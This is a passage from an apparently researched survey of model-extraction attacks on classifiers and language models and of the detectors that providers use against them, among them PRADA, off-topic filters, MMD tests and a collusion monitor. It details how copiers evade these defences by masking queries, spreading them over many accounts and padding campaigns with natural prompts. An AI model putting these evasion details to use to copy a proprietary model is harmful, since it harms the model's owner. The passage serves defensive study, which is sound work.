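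Their simplest construction lets a learner copy a noisy panel like the one above. The learner adds a mask to each query. The mask is a string of bits from a noisy parity problem whose secret only the learner knows. Under the LPN assumption, the masked query looks like a random setting of the switches. Because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, the learner can subtract most of the mask's effect from the answer, but some noise remains. With 10,000 switches and a lamp that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the corrected answer is right only about 50.9 percent of the time. The learner therefore needs roughly 17,000 masked queries to be 99 percent sure about one switch, compared with one query if it did not care about observers.

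The more general result concerns decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions about the input, as a simple loan-approval model might. Efficient algorithms can learn trees of polynomial size (the number of questions is at most a fixed power of the number of inputs, $n$) from chosen queries. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer proved that a covert learner exists if the inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits. For any yes/no function, its copy satisfies, with high probability,

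$$\text{error of copy}\;\le\;4\times\text{error of best tree}+\varepsilon,$$

where the best tree is the best one of polynomial size. If the victim is itself such a tree, the best error is zero, and the copy is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

This result needs a stronger, subexponential version of the LPN assumption, under which recovering the secret remains infeasible with $2^{\omega(\sqrt n)}$ examples and as many steps of computation. Here $\omega(\sqrt n)$ stands for a quantity that grows faster than $\sqrt n$. The simulator in the proof outputs random examples, so an efficient observer can't distinguish the copier from a client who chooses every bit of every input uniformly and independently at random.

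### Karchmer's theorem on observational defences

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) extended this to the class of observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. The difficulty is achieving both, since a provider could achieve completeness alone by admitting everyone, or soundness alone by admitting nobody.

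The theorem concerns models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound and also meet even a basic form of completeness.

The proof turns a good defence into a code-breaking program. Suppose that a defence rarely raises an alarm at clients who send random inputs, as completeness requires, but often raises one at the covert learner, as soundness requires. It is then an efficient program that tells masked queries from random ones, which contradicts the LPN assumption. So for the covert learner,

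$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\alpha+\text{a negligible amount}.$$

This has the form of the total variation bound, but the total variation distance may be large. The defence has to accept the covert learner about as often as it accepts benign clients, and the learner then obtains an accurate copy of the model, so the defence is not sound.

The learner does not need to know how the defence works or adapt to it. The theorem therefore applies to any efficient defence that examines only queries, including detectors that are trained neural networks and defences not yet invented.

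### When hard learning protects the model

The same framework also gives the provider a guarantee. Suppose a defence restricts every client to random examples drawn from the ordinary distribution of queries. Any client who still produced a good copy would have learned the model from random examples. If no efficient algorithm can do that, no efficient client can copy the model, whatever it does with the answers.

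Learning here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the learner has a high probability of finding a function that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. Karchmer's argument requires such learning to be hard on average over the models that the provider might have trained, because the existence of some hard-to-learn decision trees does not protect a provider whose own tree is easy to learn.

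Canetti and Karchmer describe a family of functions that seems hard in this average sense. For example, with 1,024 yes/no inputs, ten chosen at random form a first group and ten others form a second. The answer is the parity of the first group, reversed whenever most of the second group are yes. A tree with about a million branches can compute this, which counts as polynomial size. A learner given random examples would have about $3\times10^{23}$ candidates for the first group to search by trial and error, and no known technique seems to do much better. But a learner who chooses queries can start from random values for all the inputs and flip one at a time to see which ones change the answer. Repeating this from twenty starting points takes about 20,000 queries and will normally reveal all twenty relevant inputs. A provider that could restrict its clients to random examples would therefore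 reveal very little information about this model.

It is hard to ensure that customers use random inputs. A provider can be certain only if it draws the inputs itself, but customers want answers to their own questions. If customers submit the inputs, the provider has to test whether they are random, and by the negative theorem, no efficient test will exclude the covert learner for small trees. For those models, the guarantee therefore needs a restriction on customers that doesn't rely on efficiently testing their queries. A test is still worth having because it would stop the standard algorithms, which make telltale pairs of queries, and leave only masked queries, which require far more resources.

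### Neural networks and language models

For most models that companies sell, the guarantee fails earlier, because ordinary examples are enough to make a useful copy. Orekondy and colleagues copied image classifiers using randomly drawn photographs, and engineers routinely distil language models using ordinary prompts. A provider that limited everyone to ordinary queries would not hinder this copying.

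Covert learning is unnecessary for models that can be learned from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer call this case trivial, because the learner can ask for random examples and has nothing to hide. To stay hidden, the copier only needs to send queries that match ordinary traffic, without disguising them or assuming any limits on computation.

The networks on sale acquired their abilities by training on examples, which suggests that they are not among the hardest to learn. This is consistent with the strong lower bounds on learning deep neural networks that Liu and Moitra (2024) point to in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, some of which hold even for well-behaved inputs. Such bounds show only that a class contains some networks that are hard to learn.

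Liu and Moitra studied a simplified kind of language model in which $S$ numbers capture everything about the opening of a text that affects how it continues. Formally, the matrix of probabilities $\Pr[\text{continuation}\mid\text{opening}]$ has rank at most $S$. This family includes hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Some hidden Markov models can encode noisy parities, so researchers believe these models are hard to learn from random samples of text. Liu and Moitra proved that a learner who can choose an opening and receive a random continuation can learn any model in the family in polynomial time.

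*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) comes closer to real systems. It builds on the observation that in modern language models, a matrix of the logarithms of token probabilities has approximately low rank. Models with this property can also encode noisy parities, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm that learns any such model from queries that return logits, the scores from which token probabilities are computed.

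In principle, a provider could exploit the gap between random text and chosen openings by restricting what clients may ask. But a prompt is a chosen opening, so the provider would have to withdraw much of what it sells. It would still face copiers who are satisfied with ordinary prompts, because a copy that solves mathematics problems is valuable even if it misses some parity hidden in the original.

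### Splitting the queries among several observers

Covert learning assumes an observer who sees every query. Locally covert learning, which Holmgren and Jawale introduced in 2023, assumes an observer who sees only some of them. As Anand and colleagues describe it, the learner spreads its queries over $k$ servers, where $k$ is at least two, and aims to prevent anyone who watches only $k-1$ of them from learning the function. Because the observer is weaker, the learner no longer needs LPN or any other computational assumption.

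In the panel example, the learner can do this with two servers and an accurate lamp. The learner sends a random setting to one server and the same setting with switch 7 flipped to the other. If the two lamps differ, switch 7 belongs to the secret set. Each server sees one uniformly random setting, just as it would if the learner were asking about switch 12, so neither server alone can learn anything about the learner's purpose, even with unlimited computing power.

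A provider that examines each account separately is in the same position as those two servers. But the provider has the records of all its accounts, and if it pools them, it sees what all the servers see and the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, it would need to search for inputs from different accounts that differ in one bit. That search is feasible because 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs, far fewer than $10^{185}$. The result is therefore a reason to pool traffic, and it does not show that pooled detection must fail.

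The scheme requires all the servers to answer queries about the same function, so it does not apply to splitting queries between two companies with different models. It would apply if two cloud platforms sold access to the same proprietary model and did not share their logs.

### How far the theorem reaches

The function class is narrow. Canetti and Karchmer's learner works on any yes/no function, but its error bound is useful only when a small decision tree approximates the function well, and large neural networks are not small decision trees. If the best small tree is wrong on 12.5 percent of inputs, the bound allows the copy to be wrong on half of them, which is no better than guessing. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the number of inputs grows and gives no detection rate for a particular model.

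The input distribution matters even more. The covert learner's queries look like uniformly random bits, which hardly anyone sends to a service that identifies birds or helps with homework. Such a service could refuse random bits without losing customers, so its defence would be complete and would also stop this attack. Karchmer extended the method to certain product distributions, in which each bit may have its own probability of being 1 but all the bits are independent. The extension covers only functions that depend on a logarithmic number of inputs, about ten out of 1,024. It also doesn't cover ordinary prompts or photographs, because the words in a prompt and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

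Extending the theorem to language models would require constructing a covert learner whose queries pass for real prompts, both individually and jointly. Anand and colleagues report little progress on new covert learning algorithms in the original model since 2021. They suggest that the need for computational assumptions and the strictness of the definition may explain this.

Noise in the model's answers is separate from the noise in the masks, which the learner adds. The result for parities still holds if the model's answers are occasionally wrong, but the result for trees assumes exact answers. A provider might therefore add errors on purpose, though the theorem would no longer apply, because it covers only a provider that observes. Canetti and Karchmer also consider an intermediary who alters answers. Under similar assumptions, a learner who has some random examples with correct answers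 can either obtain a good copy or notice the tampering and stop. Deliberate errors might then still prevent copying, but the learner would know about them.

Other defences change the model that clients query. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *MISLEADER* that most existing defences assume the copier will send off-topic queries, and they propose a defence based on ensembles of distilled models. Karchmer's theorem does not rule out this kind of defence, or one that uses account records, which a mask does not disguise.

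## Testing one account at a time

The first detectors for neural networks were designed to catch copiers who were easier to detect than the covert learner. In most extraction attacks known in 2018, the copier had only a few real examples and had to make up the rest, so researchers searched each account's history for signs of artificial queries.

### Artificial queries and the traces they leave

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes two attacks of this kind. One begins with random noise, then homes in on points where the copy's answer switches from one class to another. The other begins with a small set of real images and makes new ones by changing each pixel by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes the copy less sure of its answer. Each round doubles the number of images.

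The second attack leaves a regular pattern in the distances between images. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a new image at a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from the original. An account that sends hundreds of these images will have many distances of 2.8, which a customer's own pictures are unlikely to produce.

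### How PRADA works

PRADA looks for such irregularities without judging any single image. The distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Juuti and his co-authors expected the distances between a customer's queries to do the same, and those between a copier's queries to show spikes. For each new image from an account, PRADA takes these steps:

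1. The victim classifies the image, say as a stop sign.
2. PRADA finds the nearest stored image from the same account that the victim put in the same class, and adds the distance to the account's list.
3. It stores the new image for later comparisons if this distance exceeds a threshold (the mean of the stored images' distances minus one standard deviation). This keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
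4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest.
5. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold $\delta$.

The Shapiro–Wilk statistic measures how well a set of values fits a bell curve:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

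Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar x$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ are based on where the values of a normal sample are expected to fall. A $W$ near 1 means the distances fit a normal distribution well. Doubling all the distances or adding the same amount to each leaves $W$ unchanged. PRADA therefore tests the shape of the distribution, not how far apart the images are or what they show.

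Juuti and his co-authors tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. With thresholds that produced no false alarms, it caught the pixel-changing attack after 120 queries on the digits and 430 on the signs. The attack that starts from noise took more than 5,000 queries to catch on either model. Their own attack, which made larger pixel changes, went undetected on the traffic signs because the distances between its queries happened to fit the curve for ordinary queries. A stricter threshold caught it, but also raised many false alarms when a simulated car approached a road sign and sent a series of similar pictures.

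### Why random draws from real data can pass

The zero false-alarm rate came from 30 simulated customers, who each sent 6,000 images drawn at random from a collection. Most drew from real digits or traffic signs, though some sent random pixels and still counted as ordinary customers. The random copier in Knockoff Nets chooses its queries in almost exactly the same way, so a provider who sets $\delta$ so that random draws from real data raise no alarm has little reason to expect the copier to raise one. A particular collection of photographs might still fail the test, since even the two sets of real traffic signs fitted the bell curve unequally well, but that would be due to the collection rather than the copying.

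The timing of the alarms also supports this. The pixel-changing attack started with ten real images per class, or 100 digits and 430 traffic signs, and PRADA caught it almost as soon as it switched from these to altered images. An attacker with a million photographs would never need to make that switch.

Juuti and his co-authors had set aside copiers with large collections of natural data as a different kind of adversary. All four then joined Atli in the 2019 paper on Knockoff Nets, where they acknowledge that PRADA was not designed to detect that attack. The *PRADA* paper also concedes that a copier can defeat the test by using enough accounts. Hiding a synthetic attack within one account appeared to require at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones, but natural queries remove most of the need for this padding.

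### Filtering out off-topic photographs

Atli and colleagues instead looked at what the photographs show. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a simple classifier, which learned to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They then tested it on new images from both sources:

| Victim | Copier's photographs flagged | Ordinary photographs flagged |
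|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 63% | 44% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Animals and vehicles | 96% | 4% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |

The filter worked well for specialised services and badly for everyday objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet. The results were nearly the same for photographs from OpenImages, which were not used to train the filter. This weakens the objection by Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, that training a filter on the attacker's own data is unrealistic.

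These rates are for single photographs, and testing many photographs from the same account can be more accurate. With everyday objects, the filter would flag an average of 44 out of 100 photographs from an ordinary customer and 63 out of 100 from a copier. If an alarm went off at 56 or more flags, it would catch about 94 percent of copiers and falsely accuse about 1 percent of ordinary customers, provided that each account's photographs are an independent sample. Real customers have habits, so their photographs aren't fully independent and the false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

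Pal and colleagues built a monitor, VarDetect, that examines an account's last 100 queries together. A neural network, trained on the service's own images and noisy versions of them, reduces each query to 32 numbers. VarDetect compares the account's numbers with those of the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They tested it on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. One threshold separated ImageNet photographs from ordinary images on all three, even when the ordinary images showed classes that the classifier had not learned. Of the three kinds of attack they tested, those using natural photographs were the hardest to distinguish from ordinary use.

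A copier with enough on-topic photographs removes the difference these detectors rely on, and Atli and colleagues expected their own filter to do no better than chance in this case. VarDetect could in principle still detect an unusual mix of on-topic photographs, but it compares accounts with the training data, not with customers' traffic. A copier who sends equal numbers of photographs of every bird species, as in the training set, might therefore score as more ordinary than a real birdwatcher.

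### From images to prompts

PRADA and the image filters were developed when the typical victim was a small classifier, but researchers still use PRADA as a baseline. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its query detectors, along with a later test called SEAT. SEAT uses a neural network trained to recognise when two queries are near-copies. It counts the similar pairs within an account and flags the account if there are too many.

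Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether these methods carry over to text. They used 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones. The extraction queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included ChatGPT users' medical questions, film reviews and news stories. The researchers converted each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and first ran PRADA and SEAT as close to their original form as possible. They then ran adapted versions with thresholds set on ordinary text and 1,500 queries at a time. All the traffic in this comparison was either purely ordinary or purely extraction:

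| Test | Ordinary traffic flagged | Extraction traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA, original | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| SEAT, original | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 77.8% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 100% |

In their original form, both tests flagged copiers and ordinary users at about the same rate. PRADA even flagged copiers slightly less often. SEAT had done far better on images, where Liu and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate below 0.05 percent and report that copiers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

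The adapted results show that the distances and similar pairs contain some evidence of extraction. Much of the improvement came from flagging scores that were unusual in either direction, so some extraction traffic must have differed from ordinary traffic in the opposite direction from the one PRADA and SEAT assume. Liu and colleagues' own detector, which applies MMD to the embeddings, did better still, flagging every batch of pure extraction traffic and 0.3 percent of ordinary batches.

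All these figures come from one paper, whose ordinary batches are random samples from a pool of queries. A real customer's queries are usually less varied. If someone spends a month asking about one illness, their queries might look quite unlike the pool, so false alarms could be more common on real accounts than in the paper's tests.

### When each account sends only a little

Khilar tested detectors on real accounts' histories in the single-author preprint that also supplied the bound for imitated groups. He added campaigns of about 1,640 queries a week to the WildChat log and split each among 50 accounts. Every colluding account sent as many queries as a typical ordinary account that week, about 33 on average. Some campaigns used generated mathematics or programming problems, and others used real users' prompts.

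Testing each account separately caught these campaigns in at most 1 percent of the weeks they ran, even though at least 14 percent of the accounts present were colluding. The same test raised an alarm in 5.3 percent of weeks with no campaign, against a target of 1 percent. Khilar also tried Higher Criticism, which looks for a surplus of slightly unusual accounts, but it did no better.

Some ordinary accounts, such as that of a student revising for an exam, are just as narrow as an account that sends thirty-three mathematics problems. A test that avoids flagging even the most unusual ordinary accounts will probably miss a colluding account too.

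### The base rate

Even a much better test would flag mostly innocent accounts at a large provider where few accounts are colluding. Suppose that 50 of its 100,000 accounts are colluding. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. If it also catches all 50 colluders, they make up 50 of about 1,050 flagged accounts, or less than 5 percent.

At the detection and false-alarm rates that SEAT's original version achieved on text, the provider would flag about 14,300 innocent accounts and seven or eight colluders. Choosing 14,300 accounts at random would catch about as many colluders. At the 0.3 percent false-alarm rate of Liu and colleagues' detector, the provider would flag six innocent accounts for each colluder even if it caught every colluder. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05 percent for half of the flagged accounts to be colluders.

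Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Juuti and his co-authors counted false alarms per 50 queries, so a customer who sends 6,000 queries has 120 chances to set one off in PRADA. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per 50 queries, about 11 percent of such customers would set off at least one, if the alarms were independent.

A list of 1,050 accounts can still be useful. One in 21 belongs to the campaign, compared with one in 2,000 before the test, and a provider could check the payment and network records of 1,050 accounts more thoroughly than those of 100,000. But closing all 1,050 would also close 1,000 accounts that don't belong to the campaign.

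### What one account can reveal

Whether a single-account test catches a natural campaign depends on how much evidence each query provides and how many queries each account sends. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, Wald's threshold for flagging an account is $\ln 2000$, or 7.6 nats of evidence.

Off-topic photographs sent to a specialised service provide this much evidence quickly. Atli and colleagues' filter flags 93 percent of the copier's photographs on the bird service and 7 percent of ordinary ones, so each flag adds $\ln(93/7)$, or about 2.6 nats, and three flags in a row are enough. A copier who divided 60,000 such photographs among 600 accounts would expose nearly all of the accounts. Sending only two photographs from each account, too few to produce three flags, would require about 30,000 accounts. These figures again assume that ordinary customers' off-topic photographs turn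 up at random, but a birdwatcher who keeps uploading photographs of nest boxes would also set off the alarm.

When the copier's photographs are harder to tell apart from ordinary customers' photographs, detection needs more of them from each account. On the everyday-object service, the same calculation gives about 104 photographs. For the copier who sends too many rare warblers, the stricter false-alarm rate raises the number needed from about 314 to about 520. If the queries match an ordinary customer's history, no number of them is enough to detect the copier.

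These tests help least with a general-purpose language model, because almost no prompt is off-topic for it. The provider could still catch one account that works through an entire public dataset, since few customers would do that. But 50 accounts that each send 33 mathematics problems can look like 50 students, and a provider that examines accounts one at a time cannot see that there are more of these accounts than usual.

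## Testing the pooled traffic of many accounts

Two detectors from 2026 pool the traffic of many accounts. Liu and colleagues compare all the queries in a window with past queries, whoever sent them. Khilar keeps the accounts separate and looks for a group whose queries depart from past traffic in the same direction.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Both papers use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), Liu and colleagues as their detector and Khilar as a baseline. It starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two queries are. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) sets out, the squared MMD between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

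$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Y,Y')]-2E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets.

In the earlier bird service example, ordinary queries are 70 percent garden birds, 25 percent water birds and 5 percent rarities, while a copier's are 40, 35 and 25 percent. Suppose the kernel is 1 if two photographs fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary photographs match with probability 0.555, two of the copier's match with probability 0.345, and an ordinary photograph matches one of the copier's with probability 0.38. The squared MMD is therefore $0.555+0.345-2\times0.38=0.14$.

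For text, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\big(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2\big),$$

applied to the queries' embeddings. The width $h$ is often the median distance between queries. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference in average value that any function from a restricted class can produce between $P$ and $Q$. Total variation allows every possible alarm set, so it can be large when the MMD is small. The MMD has the practical advantage that a provider can estimate it from two samples by averaging similarities.

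If a copier sends a share $\rho$ of the queries in a window, every difference from ordinary traffic is multiplied by $\rho$, and the squared MMD by $\rho^2$. In the bird example, the squared MMD falls from 0.14 to 0.009 at a 25 percent share, 0.0014 at 10 percent and 0.00035 at 5 percent. When two batches of 1,500 ordinary photographs are compared, the estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so the copier is very easy to detect at 25 percent and hard to detect at 5 percent.

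### Comparing a window with past queries

Liu and colleagues turn this into a detector in four steps:

1. Convert each query into an embedding with a small, fixed text encoder.
2. Draw 1,000 pairs of batches from a reference pool of past ordinary queries, and compute the squared MMD of each pair.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of these values.
4. Compare each new window of queries with 20 batches from the reference pool, average the 20 results, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

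The provider can set the threshold without examples of extraction. The test averages four Gaussian kernels, with widths from half to four times the median width, so the result depends little on any single choice of $h$.

They tested windows of 1,500 queries on the same 14 pairings, this time also mixing extraction queries with ordinary ones. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent and caught 59.0 percent of windows in which extraction queries made up 5 percent of the traffic, 93.7 percent at a 10 percent share, and all of them at 25 percent or more. A rival test, which averages each query's distance from the centre of ordinary traffic, caught 70.5 percent at the 5 percent share but flagged 14.2 percent of ordinary windows.

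A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce 5 percent false alarms, but the rate was only 0.3 percent because of the averaging in the last step. The threshold comes from comparisons of single pairs, whereas the score of a new window is an average over 20 references, which should vary only about half as much. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false-alarm rate was 5.3 percent.

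The detector works much better on larger windows. On five of the pairings, when extraction queries made up 5 percent of a window, it caught 1.2 percent of windows of 100 queries and 74.4 percent of windows of 1,500. At a 10 percent share, it caught 4.8 and 93.6 percent. The chance variation in the squared MMD is inversely proportional to the number of queries in the window, while the evidence scales with the square of the extraction share, $\rho^2$, so a campaign with half the share needs a window four times as large.

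Suppose that 50 of a large provider's 100,000 equally active accounts are colluding, so that they send 0.05 percent of the queries. That is one two-hundredth of the 10 percent share, and achieving the same detection rate would take a window 40,000 times as large, or 60 million queries. If each account sends 33 queries a week, the provider would need about 18 weeks of its entire traffic. Ordinary users' interests would also have to stay almost constant during that time.

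### Extraction queries in the reference pool

The detector also assumes that the reference pool is clean. Liu and colleagues put extraction queries into it, reset the threshold and repeated the tests with one random seed:

| Extraction queries in the reference | Ordinary windows flagged | Windows with 5% extraction flagged | Windows with 10% extraction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
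| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The alarm rate depends on how far the share of extraction queries in a window differs from the share in the reference traffic. The detector raises an alarm on about 60 percent of windows when the shares differ by five percentage points, on 90 percent or more when they differ by ten, and hardly ever when they are equal. The formula predicts this pattern because the squared MMD depends on the square of the difference between the shares. If a provider's past traffic contains a steady 5 percent of extraction queries, its detector will therefore rarely raise an alarm while the campaign continues at that rate, but will often raise one when the campaign stops.

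### Natural text from a different source

Many of the extraction queries in these tests were natural, but they came from a different source than the ordinary queries. Some tests paired text derived from Wikipedia with film reviews or news stories. When the copier wrapped ordinary reading-comprehension questions in a template, the detector caught every window of traffic that contained them, even when they made up only 5 percent of the queries. These tests measure whether the detector can detect a second source of text, which is much easier than catching a copier whose queries are the same kind as the service's ordinary traffic.

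The results for individual pairings support this reading. For four tasks, Liu and colleagues tried two sets of extraction queries, one of random words and one of Wikipedia text. At a 5 percent share, the detector caught 86.0 percent of windows with random words on one question-answering task, but 4.0 percent of those with Wikipedia text. On a second question-answering task, the figures were 90.7 and 4.0 percent. At a 10 percent share, it caught only 60.7 and 51.3 percent of the windows with Wikipedia text on these two tasks.

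Liu and colleagues, a larger team that includes two of the same researchers, tested the MMD detector on batches of 50 queries in a benchmark of extraction attacks and defences. It detected an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but largely failed to distinguish ordinary queries from those the copier selected from a fixed pool of chat prompts and exam-style problems. Small batches make detection harder, but dilution cannot explain the failure because these batches contained only extraction queries.

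### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's monitor keeps track of which account sent each query. Every week, it looks for a group of accounts whose queries are jointly more unusual than those of any group in past weeks.

It first makes a fingerprint of each account. For an account with queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and embeddings $\varphi(x_i)$, it draws about 300 random vectors $\omega_j$ and computes

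$$\rho(\omega_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\varphi(x_i)}.$$

Each term can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and queries with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. If an account sends 33 queries on nearly the same subject, the arrows add up to a length of almost 33. If its 33 queries are scattered over many subjects, the arrows mostly cancel, leaving a length of about $\sqrt{33}$, or six.

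Many ordinary accounts would have similar fingerprints because they ask about the same popular subjects. To correct for this, the monitor subtracts from each account's fingerprint the one expected from the same number of queries drawn at random from the previous four weeks' traffic, then rescales the result by the usual variation. The resulting vector $y_a$ measures how account $a$ differs from recent traffic. Using recent weeks allows for slow changes in what people ask about.

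The monitor then compares every pair of accounts. It stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Y$ and computes the cross-account matrix

$$C=\frac{YY^{\top}}{r},$$

where $r$ is the length of each vector. The entry for two accounts is large if they depart from past traffic in the same direction. To find a group, the monitor computes the matrix's top eigenvector, a list of weights (one per account) that is concentrated on the accounts forming the strongest pattern. The fewest accounts that carry half of the total weight become the suspected group.

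Finally, it gives the group what Khilar calls a two-scale score, which measures how closely the pooled queries cluster on broad subjects relative to how closely they cluster as near-duplicates. A group that asks many different questions on one subject scores high, while a company's script that sends the same template repeatedly tends to score lower.

### Removing each account's own term

The matrix $C$ has a weakness on its diagonal, where each account is compared with itself. Suppose one chemistry student departs from ordinary traffic by 10 units, and 50 colluding accounts each depart by 1 unit in a shared direction. If we leave out the factor $r$, the student produces a pattern of strength $10^2=100$ and the colluders together produce one of strength $50\times1^2=50$, so the top eigenvector picks out the student.

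To fix this, Khilar subtracts the average account, scales every remaining vector to length 1 and sets the diagonal to zero, a method he calls "hollowed" selection. If we ignore the small effect of subtracting the average, the student's pattern in the example disappears because it matched nobody else's. The colluders' pattern has strength 49 because each of them matches 49 others.

Hollowing also helps when the copier pads the campaign with natural prompts. If padding halves each colluder's departure from ordinary traffic, the strength of their pattern in the original matrix falls from 50 to 12.5. In the hollowed matrix it stays at 49, because padding changes the size of the departures but not their direction. Real accounts vary at random, so in practice padding weakens the agreement between colluders somewhat.

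A third version, multi-outlier selection, examines up to 20 patterns in the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest-scoring group. It can find a campaign that is only the fifth-strongest pattern of the week, but its threshold has to account for the highest score that 20 ordinary groups would produce by chance.

### Calibrating on whole weeks

Setting the threshold requires knowing how high ordinary groups score. A common shortcut is to shuffle queries or accounts from different weeks and compute the score many times. Shuffling separates students who share a deadline and colleagues who share a template, so the shuffled weeks score lower than real ones and the threshold comes out too low.

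Khilar instead computes the score for whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores. Updating the threshold is just as important, because thresholds he set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12 percent of later windows with no campaign, against a target of 1 percent.

### Twenty-four development weeks and seventeen untouched ones

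The tests used the WildChat log and treated each hashed IP address as an account. This merges people who share an address and splits people who change theirs. Khilar kept accounts with at least 10 queries in a week and replaced 50 of them with colluding accounts of typical volume. The weekly windows contained few accounts, so the colluders made up 14 to 50 percent of the total.

He designed the monitor using 24 test weeks up to April 2024. On these development weeks, the version with the original matrix caught 93 percent of campaigns that sent generated mathematics problems, 62 percent of those that sent generated programming tasks, and 1 percent of those that sent Alpaca, a generated set of instructions on many subjects. When it raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of all the colluders.

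Since he had made many design choices after seeing results on the same weeks, Khilar then froze the monitor, wrote down 13 predictions and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. A detection counted only if the alarm sounded with the campaign present and stayed silent for the same window without it. These were the results in windows of 64 to 252 accounts:

| Campaign or benign event | Two-scale, original matrix | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
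|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half padded with real prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark run from 10 ordinary accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run from 3 ordinary accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The pattern held when Khilar used a second, closely related text encoder and when he monitored every account with at least five queries. Across all these tests, the three versions caught 86 to 100 percent of the unpadded mathematics campaigns. Hollowed selection caught between 50 and 96 percent of the half-padded ones, depending on the encoder, the window and the random draw of the campaign, while the other two versions caught none. (A simple scan of topic volumes caught some too, but with more false alarms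 in two of the three settings.)

The monitor's success with unpadded campaigns was on a narrow subject that ordinary users rarely raise. The untouched weeks did not include a broad dataset like Alpaca, and the development result gives no reason to expect the monitor would catch one.

Hollowed selection caught at most 4 percent of the least detectable campaigns, which mix equal parts of real mathematics prompts and other real prompts. But with the first encoder, a random window containing such a campaign had a higher hollowed score than a random ordinary window 97 percent of the time. A provider might therefore be able to detect the campaign by adding up evidence over many weeks, though Khilar did not test this with the hollowed score. The higher scores may also be an artefact of how he built the colluding accounts. He drew each account's prompts from many users, which gave it more scattered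 interests than any real person has. Campaigns of random real prompts built the same way outscored ordinary windows 88 percent of the time, though they differed from ordinary traffic only in how they were assembled.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the tests covered so few weeks. With the first encoder, only two or three of the 17 weeks had any false alarms. On the development weeks, hollowed selection raised none in 960 windows, but those windows came from just 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble each other. Twenty-four weeks without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 12 percent. The evidence all comes from a single-author preprint and one log of consumer chat, so a provider selling API access would need to repeat the tests on its own traffic.

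### Why one test had two false-alarm rates

Khilar also ran the MMD test of Liu and colleagues on the development weeks. It flagged 11.6 percent of campaign-free windows, although he had set the threshold to flag 1 percent. In the original paper, the test flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary windows with a threshold set to flag 5 percent.

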